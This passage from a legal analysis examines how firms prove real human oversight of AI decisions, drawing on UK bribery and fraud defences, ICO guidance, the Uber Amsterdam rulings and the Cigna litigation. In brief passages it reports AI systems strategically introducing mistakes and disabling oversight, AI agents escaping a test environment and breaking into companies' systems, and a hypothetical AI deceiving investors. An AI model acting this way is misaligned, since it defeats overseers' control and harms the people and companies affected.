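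The memo creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular method of record-keeping. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that prosecutors may give credit to a risk-based programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct. Detecting the problem early enough to fix and report it can "strongly support" a finding that the programme worked. Skansen made a similar argument about the payment it had stopped, and lost. A US company might do better, because it would be arguing to a prosecutor with discretion over charges.

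Technical permissions, or an instruction to "follow the law", do not by themselves show that controls are effective. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force that worked on the memo, said in the Department of Justice's announcement (2026) that companies should "welcome independent testing". Like the SFO's periodic audit, such testing produces evidence that does not depend on the word of the person who gave the approval.

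### Why prosecutors did not charge Morgan Stanley

In April 2012, the Justice Department said it would take no action against Morgan Stanley, even though one of the bank's managing directors had just pleaded guilty to evading its controls. Thomas Fox, a Houston lawyer, told Compliance Week that the department had never before declined to pursue a company whose employee had broken the US foreign bribery law.

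The employee, Garth Peterson, ran the Shanghai office of the bank's real estate business. The Department of Justice's *Peterson Criminal Information* (2012), the document that charged him, describes the scheme. In 2004, a Morgan Stanley fund bought a tower in Shanghai with help from a senior executive of Yongye, a company owned by a district government. Peterson later urged the bank to return the favour by selling Yongye a stake in the tower. The bank agreed, and in 2006 it sold 12% at the 2004 price to a shell company that Peterson said belonged to Yongye. The shell company in fact belonged to Peterson, a Canadian lawyer and the Yongye executive, who counted as a government official. The official's share gave him an immediate paper profit of about $2.88 million.

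Morgan Stanley had an unusually full set of compliance records. It trained groups of staff in Asia on its anti-corruption policies at least 54 times. (The charging document dates these sessions to 2000–2008, and the press release to 2002–2008.) It trained Peterson at least seven times and sent him at least 35 reminders, which included written training material that he kept in his office, circulars about gifts and entertainment, and policies for the Beijing Olympics. The bank also required him several times to certify his compliance in writing, and kept the certificates in his permanent employment record.

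The bank also employed more than 500 compliance officers and ran a 24-hour telephone hotline with staff who could take calls in Chinese. Several employees had to take part in approving payments above the amounts set in a contract. Compliance staff monitored transactions, audited randomly chosen people in high-risk areas, and combined expense reports to look for illicit payments.

Prosecutors said in the Department of Justice press release announcing the decision, *Former Morgan Stanley Managing Director Pleads Guilty*, that they had considered all the circumstances, including controls that gave "reasonable assurances" that employees were not bribing officials. The bank had also reported the matter voluntarily and cooperated throughout, they said. They did not say how much weight each factor carried, so the decision doesn't show that the records alone would have been enough.

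### Would the same records persuade a prosecutor now?

Morgan Stanley would probably escape prosecution in the US today, but its training records might matter less. On 10 March 2026, the Justice Department adopted a single enforcement policy for all corporate crime except antitrust. According to *DOJ's First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy*, by the law firm Manatt, the department will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates and puts things right, unless certain aggravating circumstances apply. Morgan Stanley disclosed its misconduct and cooperated. Putting things right still involves compliance. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, lists a root-cause analysis, an effective risk-based programme, employee discipline and retention of business records.

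If prosecutors did examine the records, the number of trainings and reminders would probably not impress them much. Those records prove that Peterson knew the rules, which helps show that he deceived his employer. They are weak evidence that the controls worked, since he broke the rules anyway. The content of the training is more persuasive, because Morgan Stanley had specifically taught Peterson that employees of Chinese state-owned companies could count as government officials, which was the point at issue in his scheme.

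The bank's records of its checks on business partners are stronger evidence, because they show work that people did. Before the 2006 sale, the bank examined Yongye and two genuine offshore companies connected with it. Its checks on Yongye included searching government records, visiting the offices and making a phone call under a pretext. For one of the offshore companies, an international law firm reviewed 50 documents and interviewed the company's lawyer and management.

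But that lawyer and one of the managers went on to join Peterson in the scheme. When Morgan Stanley later investigated the shell company, Peterson and the lawyer lied about who owned it, and Peterson exploited the trust the earlier checks had created. Prosecutors today might ask whether the bank ever confirmed the ownership with someone outside that group. They might also ask which approvals applied to the sale. The detailed approval process described in the charging document covered payments by the bank, but Peterson's scheme moved value out by selling property at a low price.

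The public documents do not include the results of the audits and tests, the number of suspicious payments that compliance staff found, or the number of deals that the bank refused. Prosecutors may have seen such figures privately. Without them, an outsider can see that Morgan Stanley made a serious effort, but not how often its controls caught anything, which is what the department's third question is about.

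One critic writing on JD Supra calls the bank's compliance record exemplary except that the bank did not adequately monitor Peterson. The critic says Peterson's supervisors warned him that he was breaking the law and told him to drop the deals, but he ignored them. According to the charging document, however, he arranged the official's investment without his superiors' knowledge or consent. The difference would matter a great deal to a prosecutor. If the supervisors knew nothing, Peterson's lies defeated an otherwise working control. If they told him to stop and did not check that he had, the bank had a warning on file and failed to act on it.

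The UK defence would be harder to prove with the same records. Morgan Stanley began its risk-based anti-corruption audits in 2007, after the March 2006 sale. US prosecutors can count improvements made by the time they decide on charges, but a UK jury deciding whether the bank had adequate procedures would have to disregard those audits.

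## Does the test used for bribery and fraud carry over to AI oversight?

The test works well for judging evidence of oversight, but badly as the basis for a criminal offence. The hiring firm does not commit fraud when its manager approves a mistaken rejection, and its AI tool cannot commit a crime. But if someone asks whether the manager really reviewed the applications, the firm is in much the same position as a company that has to prove its anti-bribery controls worked.

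### Why borrow the test?

A rejected applicant can't tell from the letter whether anyone read her application, but the firm has the log and can ask the manager. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) makes this point about the fraud offence, where the burden of proof "sits where the evidence sits, with the company".

With AI, the company may hold only part of the evidence. A firm that buys a hiring tool knows what its own manager did, but the vendor may know far more about how the tool works. The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) notes that trade secrets often protect the technical details. *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026), an article by the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to negotiate contracts that let them see a tool's limitations and audit its content. A firm that buys a tool without such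 terms makes its own oversight harder to prove.

In both fields, people usually examine a control after it has failed, and written policies are easy to write but prove little. No organisation can check everything in either field, so it makes sense to expect more review of a tool used to reject job applicants than of one used to draft meeting notes.

The Home Office's *Guidance to organisations on the offence of failure to prevent fraud* also sets a precedent for using the principles outside the offence. It recommends them to smaller organisations as good practice, although only large ones can commit the offence.

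### AI errors are easier to count than bribes

Bribes are rare, and the people who pay them hide them. A company that has found none can't be sure whether its controls work or its employees hide bribes well. An AI tool that screens thousands of applications will make mistakes regularly, and the applications stay on file, so people can check its decisions.

Suppose a second recruiter looks at 200 applications that the tool recommended refusing, without seeing the recommendations, and thinks that 20 of the applicants deserved an interview. If the manager had overruled the tool on only two of those 20, the firm would have learned something about her review that no training certificate could reveal. (The second recruiter may be wrong about some of them, of course.)

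This difference is a reason to ask for better proof of AI oversight than of anti-bribery controls. What a company can reasonably do depends partly on cost, and a bank can't cheaply test whether its staff would catch a bribe. The hiring firm can test its manager in a few days, so it has less excuse for relying on policies and certificates.

The contrast is weaker for AI agents that act on their own over many steps. Their most serious failures may be so rare that a sample of routine work contains none, and some failures may be hidden. The Law Commission cites studies in which advanced systems introduced mistakes strategically and disabled oversight mechanisms. A clean record for such agents could be as ambiguous as it is for bribery.

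### Can an AI system be an "associated person"?

An AI agent that answers investors' emails arguably performs services for the company, as an associated person would. But section 199 of the 2023 Act requires the associate to be "a person", and AI systems have no legal personality. The Law Commission likewise refers to an "associated natural person" when describing how companies become criminally liable through others. The agent would also have to commit the fraud, and fraud requires a guilty state of mind.

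The Law Commission gives an example of the gap this can leave. A company lets an AI system handle all its communication with investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products persuade more people to invest, and starts making them. No employee reads the messages before they go out. It is a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly, but nobody at the company knew of any particular statement. A prosecutor might also struggle to prove that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. If so, there would be no criminal liability for the false statements. Section 199 would not apply, because no associated person has committed fraud.

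The result changes when a person approves the output. In WilmerHale's example, a listed company uses AI to draft an announcement, and the draft describes a project as a profitable contract. The finance director knows the contract is still under negotiation but approves the draft without qualification to raise the share price, assuming the company can blame the AI system if anyone questions the announcement. The negotiations then collapse. A court would ask whether ordinary decent people would call the director's conduct dishonest, given what the director knew. The AI system's role in introducing the error would be "largely irrelevant". If the approval was fraud, the director is the associated person, and the company is liable under section 199 unless it proves its defence.

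The offence can apply to a company whose reviewer dishonestly lets a false statement through, but may not apply to a company that had no reviewer. This gives companies a reason to avoid human review. That incentive is limited, because a person who sets up a system expecting it to deceive investors could commit fraud without approving any of its messages.

Training records showing that the company taught the director that AI drafts often contain invented facts would support its claim to have had reasonable procedures. They would also help the prosecution prove that the director knew the draft might be false. WilmerHale thinks that approving a draft without checking it, while understanding those limitations, may itself be evidence of dishonesty. Carelessness alone is not fraud, as when a reviewer is merely bored or rushed.

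### Most AI errors are not crimes

When a tool marks down a good applicant because of a faulty transcript, the mistake matters to her, but it is not on the 2023 Act's list of fraud offences. Ministers can extend that list only to offences of dishonesty, offences similar to those already on it, and certain money laundering offences, so a duty to prevent careless AI decisions would need new legislation.

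This rules out the offence for most AI oversight, but a regulator, an auditor or a court hearing a civil claim could still ask the same questions about proof. They would have to decide what counts as a failure, which criminal law already defines for bribery and fraud. One bribe is enough to make a company defend its procedures in court, but if one wrong output were enough, every company that used AI would be defending its procedures all the time. It would be more sensible to examine the procedures only after a serious harm or a pattern of errors, and then ask whether the review was good enough to catch a reasonable share of mistakes.

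### Thin case law and hindsight

The courts offer little in the way of a standard to copy, because the case law consists mainly of the Skansen verdict and a few negotiated agreements. These agreements are infrequent, and the Ultra agreement in May 2026 was the Serious Fraud Office's first since 2021. WilmerHale warns that a company's acceptance of the underlying crime in negotiations is quite different from proof of each element before a jury.

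But the cases include useful accounts of how approvals fail, such as a committee that received false information and a form that staff completed months late. Someone investigating AI review could look for the same faults without knowing exactly where a jury would draw the line. The cases can't be used to work out how many errors a reviewer should catch.

Hindsight is harder to deal with. Everyone who judges the procedures knows that they failed, so a warning that looked minor at the time can look decisive. The law tries to limit this by having the court judge the procedures as they stood on a fixed date. Prosecutors also have to consider the defence before they bring charges. Travers Smith explains that they should not proceed if they think the company had adequate or reasonable procedures, because a conviction would be unlikely. Even with these safeguards, prosecutors and jurors know that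 the procedures failed.

AI oversight allows a better answer because a firm can test it before anyone complains. If the hiring firm tested the manager's review in March and a complaint arrived in September, nobody could have shaped the March result to fit the complaint. The firm could also decide in advance how many missed errors would make it slow down the queue or retrain her. A court could then apply a standard the firm had set before anyone knew about the harm. This helps only a firm that acted on its results, though, because a bad result that managers ignored would be strong evidence against the firm.

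### The route with no procedures defence

UK prosecutors have another way to convict a company. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, an organisation commits any offence that a senior manager commits while "acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority". A 2023 rule did this only for economic crimes.

A senior manager is "an individual" with a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation, or in deciding how to run it. An AI system therefore can't be one, even if it runs much of the business. The hiring manager who clicks "approve" probably isn't one either, but the firm's head of human resources might be. The manager doesn't need to have had permission to commit the crime. According to Travers Smith, under the government's explanatory notes it is enough that the manager was authorised to do that type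 of act.

The government argued in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) that the older "directing mind" test disadvantaged small firms, because prosecutors could easily identify the one or two directors who ran them.

Under section 250, the company cannot defend itself by proving that it had good procedures, and the prosecution need not show that the manager meant to benefit the company. *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that a company could in theory be guilty of a fraud in which a senior manager stole from it. The directing-mind test never had a good-procedures defence either, as Slaughter and May acknowledged in a second briefing that June.

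The finance director in WilmerHale's example would almost certainly be a senior manager. If approving the announcement was fraud, prosecutors could therefore charge the company with the fraud itself, and the company's rules on checking AI drafts would be no defence. Those rules would matter more if a junior press officer had approved the announcement, because section 250 would not apply and prosecutors would have to rely on section 199.

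Sections 199 and 250 give companies different incentives to keep evidence. Under section 199, the company has the burden of proof, so it will probably lose without records. Under section 250, the prosecution has to prove the manager's crime, and the company's own files may help prove it, such as a saved prompt asking for "a positive investor update" or an email warning the director that nobody had signed the contract. A company worried only about section 250 would therefore have some reason to keep fewer records.

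There are several reasons not to. Prosecutors can charge the same conduct under both routes, and Slaughter and May expects them to do so in some cases. They must also decide whether prosecuting is in the public interest, and evidence that the manager broke clear rules and hid it could persuade them not to charge the company. That decision matters more for crimes that aren't on the mainly economic list of offences eligible for a deferred prosecution agreement, because prosecutors can then only prosecute or do nothing.

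The best reason to keep records is that they might show the manager did not commit the crime. If the finance director had compared the draft with the contract file and honestly believed that both parties had signed, there would be no fraud to attribute to the company. Section 250 therefore still gives a company reason to keep good evidence of what its senior managers personally checked and believed, but much less reason to document the system around them.

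All of this is a prediction about how companies and prosecutors will behave. Prosecutors had brought no case under the 2023 version of the rule by May 2026, more than two years after it took effect.

### Proposals for an AI offence

The UK currently has no offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. The most developed recent proposal for one is Slabe's, published in August 2026. Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and former lawyer, was responding to an incident that July in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of at least two companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. A person who did this would have committed several crimes, but Slabe argues that no existing offence "squarely fits" when AI agents do it.

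The proposed offence borrows the structure of section 199, but Slabe offers it mainly to the US Congress. The prosecution would have to prove two things:

- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute;
- the defendant developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally.

The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Nobody would have to prove that the AI system knew or intended anything, or that its conduct matched the definition of an existing crime. Slabe describes this as, in substance, "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed".

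Other scholars propose different liability rules. Mihailis Diamantis would treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own, much as US law already treats an employee's. Slabe objects that this would make the company's precautions irrelevant to its guilt, and that courts would have to infer a state of mind from patterns of harm that may be difficult to prove. Gabriel Weil would make developers pay for the damage however careful they had been. Slabe has some sympathy with that as a way to compensate victims, but thinks only a criminal conviction publicly condemns what the company did. Slabe rejects strict *criminal* liability because it would convict careful developers along with negligent ones.

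The Law Commission is more cautious about whether the law needs to change. It proposes no reforms in its paper and observes that plenty of harm caused by people also leads to no criminal liability. A liability gap is a problem only if it defeats the purpose of liability. The Commission discusses giving some AI systems legal personality, which might in principle let them become associated persons, but warns that developers could use such systems as "liability shields".

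The UK government has also preferred regulation to a new crime in at least one related debate. In March 2026, the House of Lords voted to criminalise developing or supplying chatbots that produce certain content. According to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, the government favoured extending the Online Safety Act instead. The 2026 Act lets ministers extend it to cover illegal AI-generated content, and requires a progress report by 31 December 2026 unless they have put draft regulations before Parliament by then. These powers concern the providers of AI services and do not set a test for whether an employer's staff reviewed an output.

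Slabe's offence would not set one for the hiring firm either, because it covers only companies that both develop and deploy a system, and the firm bought its tool. Slabe's claim that a responsible lab "would have little to worry about" is optimistic. AI companies would be unsure what counts as "reasonable precautions", much as other companies have been unsure what counts as "adequate procedures", at least until courts had decided some cases. The proposal does show that the defence can work without an underlying crime if the law defines the harm clearly enough.

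### The parts that carry over

The organisation should have to prove that the oversight happened. It would be unfair to ask a rejected applicant to show that a manager she has never met didn't open her file. (Whether the firm has that burden in law depends on the kind of claim she brings.)

The evidence should cover the time when the decision was made. This is harder to achieve for AI tools than for an anti-bribery policy, because a vendor can change the model while the firm's written procedure stays the same. WilmerHale advises companies to review the risks after any material change to a model. If the manager's review was tested before an update, the result may be poor evidence of how well she caught errors afterward.

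The evidence should show what the reviewer did. For a company's published statements, WilmerHale expects the reviewer to check the sources as well as the final text, and the company to keep the prompts, drafts and edits. The hiring firm would similarly need evidence that the manager opened the application and compared it with the tool's reasons for rejecting it.

How much a company checks and records should depend on the risk. WilmerHale would put the most effort into AI that affects statements to investors, customers and regulators, and would make a named senior manager accountable for the higher-risk uses. A firm might reasonably check a small sample of its AI-written meeting notes and keep almost no record of the checks, but it would need a much better reason to treat job rejections the same way.

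## How have courts and regulators told real human review from a token step?

Data protection law gives people extra protection when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. An organisation may avoid the resulting duties if it can point to a human reviewer, so regulators and courts have to decide whether the review was real. They have mostly wanted evidence of what the reviewer did in the case at issue.

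### The UK test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added article 22A to the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. Under that article, a decision counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The rules apply only to significant decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, such as a recruitment tool's automatic rejection of an applicant.

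The same Act changed the consequences of failing the test. UK law used to prohibit significant decisions made solely by automated means, except under specific conditions. Organisations may now make such decisions if they put certain safeguards in place, according to *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The hiring firm could therefore lawfully let its tool reject applicants with no manager involved, as long as it provided the safeguards, which include a way to contest the decision. Tighter restrictions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. A firm that relies on a manager who only clicks "approve" may end up without real review and without the safeguards, which it believed it didn't need.

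The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance updated on 31 March 2026, sets out five criteria for meaningful involvement. (ADM stands for automated decision-making.) The human reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
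- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The regulator put this text out for consultation and planned a final version afterwards, so the wording may change.

The hiring firm could document most of these criteria before the manager saw any applications. The exception is whether she took the relevant data into account, because that depends on what she did with each application.

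The ICO says that reviewers should apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. If a manager carefully read one rejected application in ten, the firm might learn a lot about how accurate the tool is, but the other nine decisions would still legally be solely automated.

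The draft also tells organisations to keep a record of *how* the human was involved, which a log of clicks does not show.

Some other human work doesn't count because of when it happens. People who design or build a system finish long before it makes a decision about anyone. Someone who only types in the data doesn't count either. In one of the regulator's examples, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. That decision is solely automated, even though a person can review it afterwards.

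Earlier human work can also matter if it leaves the system with nothing to decide. A business might choose which payment cards it accepts and have software turn away the rest. The regulator treats that as a decision by the business, because the software only applies a simple rule. It contrasts this with a lettings platform that assesses someone's rental history, payments and behaviour to decide whether they may rent an expensive property. A hiring tool would be closer to the payment card example if it filtered out applicants without a required driving licence, and closer to the lettings platform if it scored their suitability.

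In the draft's example of meaningful involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a certain number of times, and the HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The example is of limited help because it takes the manager's review as given, when an employer would have to prove it in a dispute. The review is also easy, since the manager can compare a few clock times with the employee's shifts. A suitability score of 43 is much harder to review, and the regulator accepts that complex profiling can be difficult for reviewers to explain or challenge.

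*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), written before the draft guidance, criticises the Act for leaving "meaningful" vague. It warns that an organisation may be able to avoid the safeguards by having a person formally present, even when the system in effect decides alone. The paper considers systems that give a case more human attention when the model is uncertain. In one design, a person decides the uncertain cases without the model's help. That person may well be meaningfully involved, but reviewers may rubber-stamp the cases in which the model is confident. The organisation could then show an impressive file of human decisions, all from the uncertain cases. The five criteria partly answer this criticism because they also apply to confident predictions, but they don't specify how much attention is enough.

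### Employers who thought a person was deciding

*Meaningful human involvement*, part of the ICO's report on automated recruitment, also compares employers' claims about human involvement with what their hiring managers did. Most of the employers thought their tools supported decisions rather than made them, but the evidence indicated that in practice they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

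The tools typically scored each candidate for suitability or "fit", based on written applications, skills tests and similar material. Recruiters had set the weights for qualities such as being adaptable or resourceful. Employers said they required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and then select by hand who went on to the next stage. They argued that this was meaningful involvement.

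They could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The regulator often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Managers rubber-stamped the scores of some of these candidates, and nobody intervened for others.

The report includes a case study of an employer whose tool rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. She starts with the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator concludes that the red candidates' rejections are solely automated, although a person clicked the button. A green candidate in the same round may have had a proper review.

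So the manager's access to the answers, her training and the instruction to review everyone were not enough to show that real review had happened. The employer could have produced all three as evidence if a red candidate complained. An average review time could also mislead. If the manager spent ten minutes on each green candidate and two seconds on each red one, her average could look respectable even though the people most likely to complain had received almost no review.

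The regulator contrasts this with a recruiter who goes through every candidate's score, profile and interview answers, weighs up the tool's recommendation, and decides whether each candidate progresses. The recruiter also has information from outside the tool, such as CVs. This involvement is meaningful, so the rules on automated decisions don't apply. The report gives no threshold for cases between these two examples. A manager who spends thirty seconds on each red candidate, for instance, has done more than glance but may not have weighed anything up. At a roundtable the regulator held, participants said that showing human involvement was not tokenistic was a key challenge.

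These findings are a reason to distrust surveys in which organisations describe their own oversight. The draft impact assessment cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. That research covered all uses of AI, not just decisions about people. The assessment also notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers from this human involvement that solely automated decisions are fairly rare. But most of the employers in the recruitment study used the same description, and the regulator found that it was wrong. However, some recruiters do report full automation. The study mentions a survey of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

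According to the regulator, an employer with this problem must either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. The second option may be more honest for a firm with thousands of applicants and one manager.

### Uber's team in Kraków

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's disputed claim of human review. Uber had accused four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, of fraud, deactivated their accounts and ended its agreements with them. According to the lawyer van Helden (2021), in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, the allegations included posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, and manipulating the app to find the more expensive rides before accepting them.

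The drivers sued under article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. They argued that software had dismissed them. Uber agreed that software had detected the suspected fraud, but said people had decided to dismiss the drivers.

Uber said its software applied dozens of rules to flag possible fraud and passed each case to a specialist risk team. Team members investigated the facts, following internal protocols and using their own knowledge and experience. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the appeal by the law firm BDK Advokati, the protocols required them to look beyond the software's information for other facts that might confirm or rule out fraud. Uber could deactivate an account only if two team members agreed.

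This would be a good procedure if the staff followed it, because it has two reviewers, a duty to look for other evidence, and apparently no pressure to accept the software's suspicion. Van Helden reports that the Amsterdam District Court relied on Uber's explanation in 2021 when it found that there had been "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim. Uber welcomed the ruling in a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, saying that the court had confirmed meaningful human involvement in its processes.

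The Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had not shown that the work of its risk team, which was based in Kraków in Poland, was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The published accounts of the judgment identify several gaps in Uber's evidence:

- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, according to BDK Advokati.
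- It did not make clear what qualifications and knowledge those employees had. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's conclusion that there was "insufficient evidence of actual human intervention".
- The court saw no sign that Uber had contacted these three drivers or given them a chance to put their side.
- There were no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then used the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent, as WageIndicator's *April 2023* records.

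The last gap concerns drivers who were not in the case. Uber might have filled it by showing that its team had cleared some of the drivers whom the software suspected. Clearing even one in twenty would have given the court some reason to think that the investigations were real. Similarly, the Serious Fraud Office asks for the outcomes of a policy as well as its text.

Uber lost because it described a procedure but did not prove that anyone had followed it for these drivers. The court did not find that the Kraków team had failed to investigate, and two employees may have gone through each driver's file and honestly agreed that it showed fraud. The lower court had accepted much the same description as sufficient, but the higher court wanted evidence to support it. Fountain Court, the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the drivers' side, also notes that the appeal overturned the earlier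 decision on this point.

Uber disputed the criticism. It told the press it had "robust processes", including meaningful human review, and that the rulings related only to a few drivers it deactivated between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances.

#### The driver whose review the court accepted

The fourth driver (plaintiff 3 in the judgment) lost on the question of human review. Uber said it had held a personal interview with this driver before deactivating the account, and the driver did not dispute this. The court found that this made it plausible that a person had really intervened. Uber's message to this driver also gave details of the alleged behaviour, while its messages to the other three did not. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the case, confirms that the court refused one driver's request for information about how the algorithms worked.

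The interview is useful evidence partly because the driver was there and could have said so if Uber had invented it. Nobody outside the company could say whether two employees in Kraków had opened a file. A rejected job applicant is usually in the same position as the other three drivers, unable to confirm that anyone reviewed the decision.

Still, an interview shows that somebody heard the driver's side, but not that the interviewer could have changed the outcome or was open to doing so. The court accepted the human role as plausible based on an undisputed fact, and it might have wanted more evidence if the driver had argued that the conversation was a formality. An employer also couldn't interview every applicant it wanted to reject, but it could get some of the same benefit by asking borderline candidates a question about their application and keeping the answer.

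#### What happened when Uber tried again

Uber had to give the drivers who won information about the automated decisions, including the factors behind them and their relative weight. In October 2023, the District Court ruled that Uber had failed to do this for two drivers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database, records penalties of €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

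According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU, Uber responded by supplying more information about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, and by arguing again that the decisions had not been automated. The court rejected this. A company that wants to rely on its reviewers therefore needs the evidence ready when a court first examines the question, because it may not be able to present it later.

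### The 2026 fine against Uber

The Dutch Data Protection Authority later fined Uber €824,990,000 in a related case, in August 2026. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events from 2018 to 2022. The regulator found no reviewer at the point that mattered, so it didn't have to decide whether a reviewer's work was symbolic.

Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, such as taking long detours to raise the fare. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some permanently. The French regulator, the CNIL, worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart and says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that there was a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

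Uber disputes part of this. According to Sterling's Reuters article, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says fraud suspensions were usually brief and it never automated permanent deactivations. It also says few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe deactivated for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, so a court may still reduce or overturn the fine.

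The temporary blocks are the more instructive part of the decision because they show why the timing of a review matters. Uber says that a person reviewed a fraud case before any *permanent* deactivation. Even if that is right, the driver had already lost access to work when the software imposed the first block. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. The ICO's draft takes the same approach to timing, although UK law would now allow an automatic block with the right safeguards. A company whose process has several steps therefore has to ask which of them have serious effects and whether a person reviews each of those before it happens, since a review at the end may come too late.

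The Dutch authority has also considered what a reviewer has to do. In March 2025 it consulted on draft advice which, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule an algorithm and to use it when warranted. The second part is more demanding than the ICO's criterion of authority to change a decision. It suggests looking at the override rate, the share of the system's outputs that reviewers change or reject. A rate of zero over several thousand cases would be hard to explain unless the system made almost no mistakes. (The EU rule itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn it into a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, which would bring it closer to the UK's.)

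### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

In the United States, review time has become an issue in litigation over health insurance. ProPublica reported in March 2023, citing internal company documents, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna covered for it, and doctors then signed off the refusals in batches.

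Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California that July. They alleged the company had let an algorithm refuse claims that a doctor was supposed to review individually. Cigna rejected the criticism and said PxDx was a simple tool for speeding up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care.

In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to go ahead. At that stage, a US court asks whether the allegations would support a legal claim if true. The judge therefore made no finding about how long the doctors spent, so the 1.2 seconds remained an allegation.

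If the figure is right, it would be strong evidence against individual review, because nobody can open and read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But it is an average, so a few doctors might have examined some claims properly while others approved large batches at once. Cigna's point about simplicity doesn't help to prove that individual review took place. It is an argument that such review was unnecessary, since each case may have left little to judge if the software only matched codes against a list that doctors had written.

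A very short review time is much stronger evidence that no real review happened than a long one is that it did. A manager who leaves an application open while she makes coffee will log more time than a colleague who reads it quickly and spots a mistake. If a firm required at least two minutes per case, its reviewers could comply by waiting.

### What each decision-maker treated as proof

The table leaves out Cigna, because the 2025 ruling did not decide whether its doctors' review was real.

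| Decision-maker | Evidence of human review | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam District Court, 2021 | Uber's description of its protocols and of a unanimous decision by two employees | Real |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2023, three drivers | Much the same description, with nothing to show the reviewers' knowledge, their influence or any contact with the drivers | Not proved |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2023, fourth driver | An undisputed interview before deactivation | Plausibly real |
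| Dutch regulator, 2026 | No person involved before the software blocked the driver | Absent |
| UK regulator, recruitment case study | Access to every candidate's answers and training to review all the scores, but only a glance at red candidates | Rubber-stamping for the reds |

Only the District Court accepted a description of the procedure as enough evidence of human review. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling, so a company would be unwise to rely on it. The Court of Appeal and the UK regulator both looked for signs that a person had affected the particular decision, or had at least tried to check whether it was right.

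They also judged each person's case separately. In this respect the test is stricter than the defence to a bribery charge, where a company can argue that one failure does not make its procedures inadequate. If the hiring manager reviewed 95% of applications properly, the firm would have good evidence of a working system, but the applicants in the other 5% would still have received solely automated decisions. The firm's general record could make it more believable that she reviewed a particular application, but it could not outweigh a log showing that she never opened that application.

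The burden of proof made a large difference in Amsterdam. The drivers had no access to the Kraków office, but they won because the court expected Uber to explain what its staff had done there. The patients suing Cigna have to prove their own case, which is much harder without internal documents like the ones ProPublica obtained. An organisation with no records could therefore lose the first kind of dispute and win the second on the same facts.

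None of these courts and regulators measured how often the reviewers were right. The Court of Appeal came closest by considering the reviewers' qualifications and the lack of examples, but it did not ask how many innocent drivers the Kraków team had cleared or failed to clear. Under the ICO's criteria, a trained manager who read every application, considered the relevant data and had full authority to disagree would count as meaningfully involved even if she accepted nearly all of the tool's mistakes.

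## How often do human reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?

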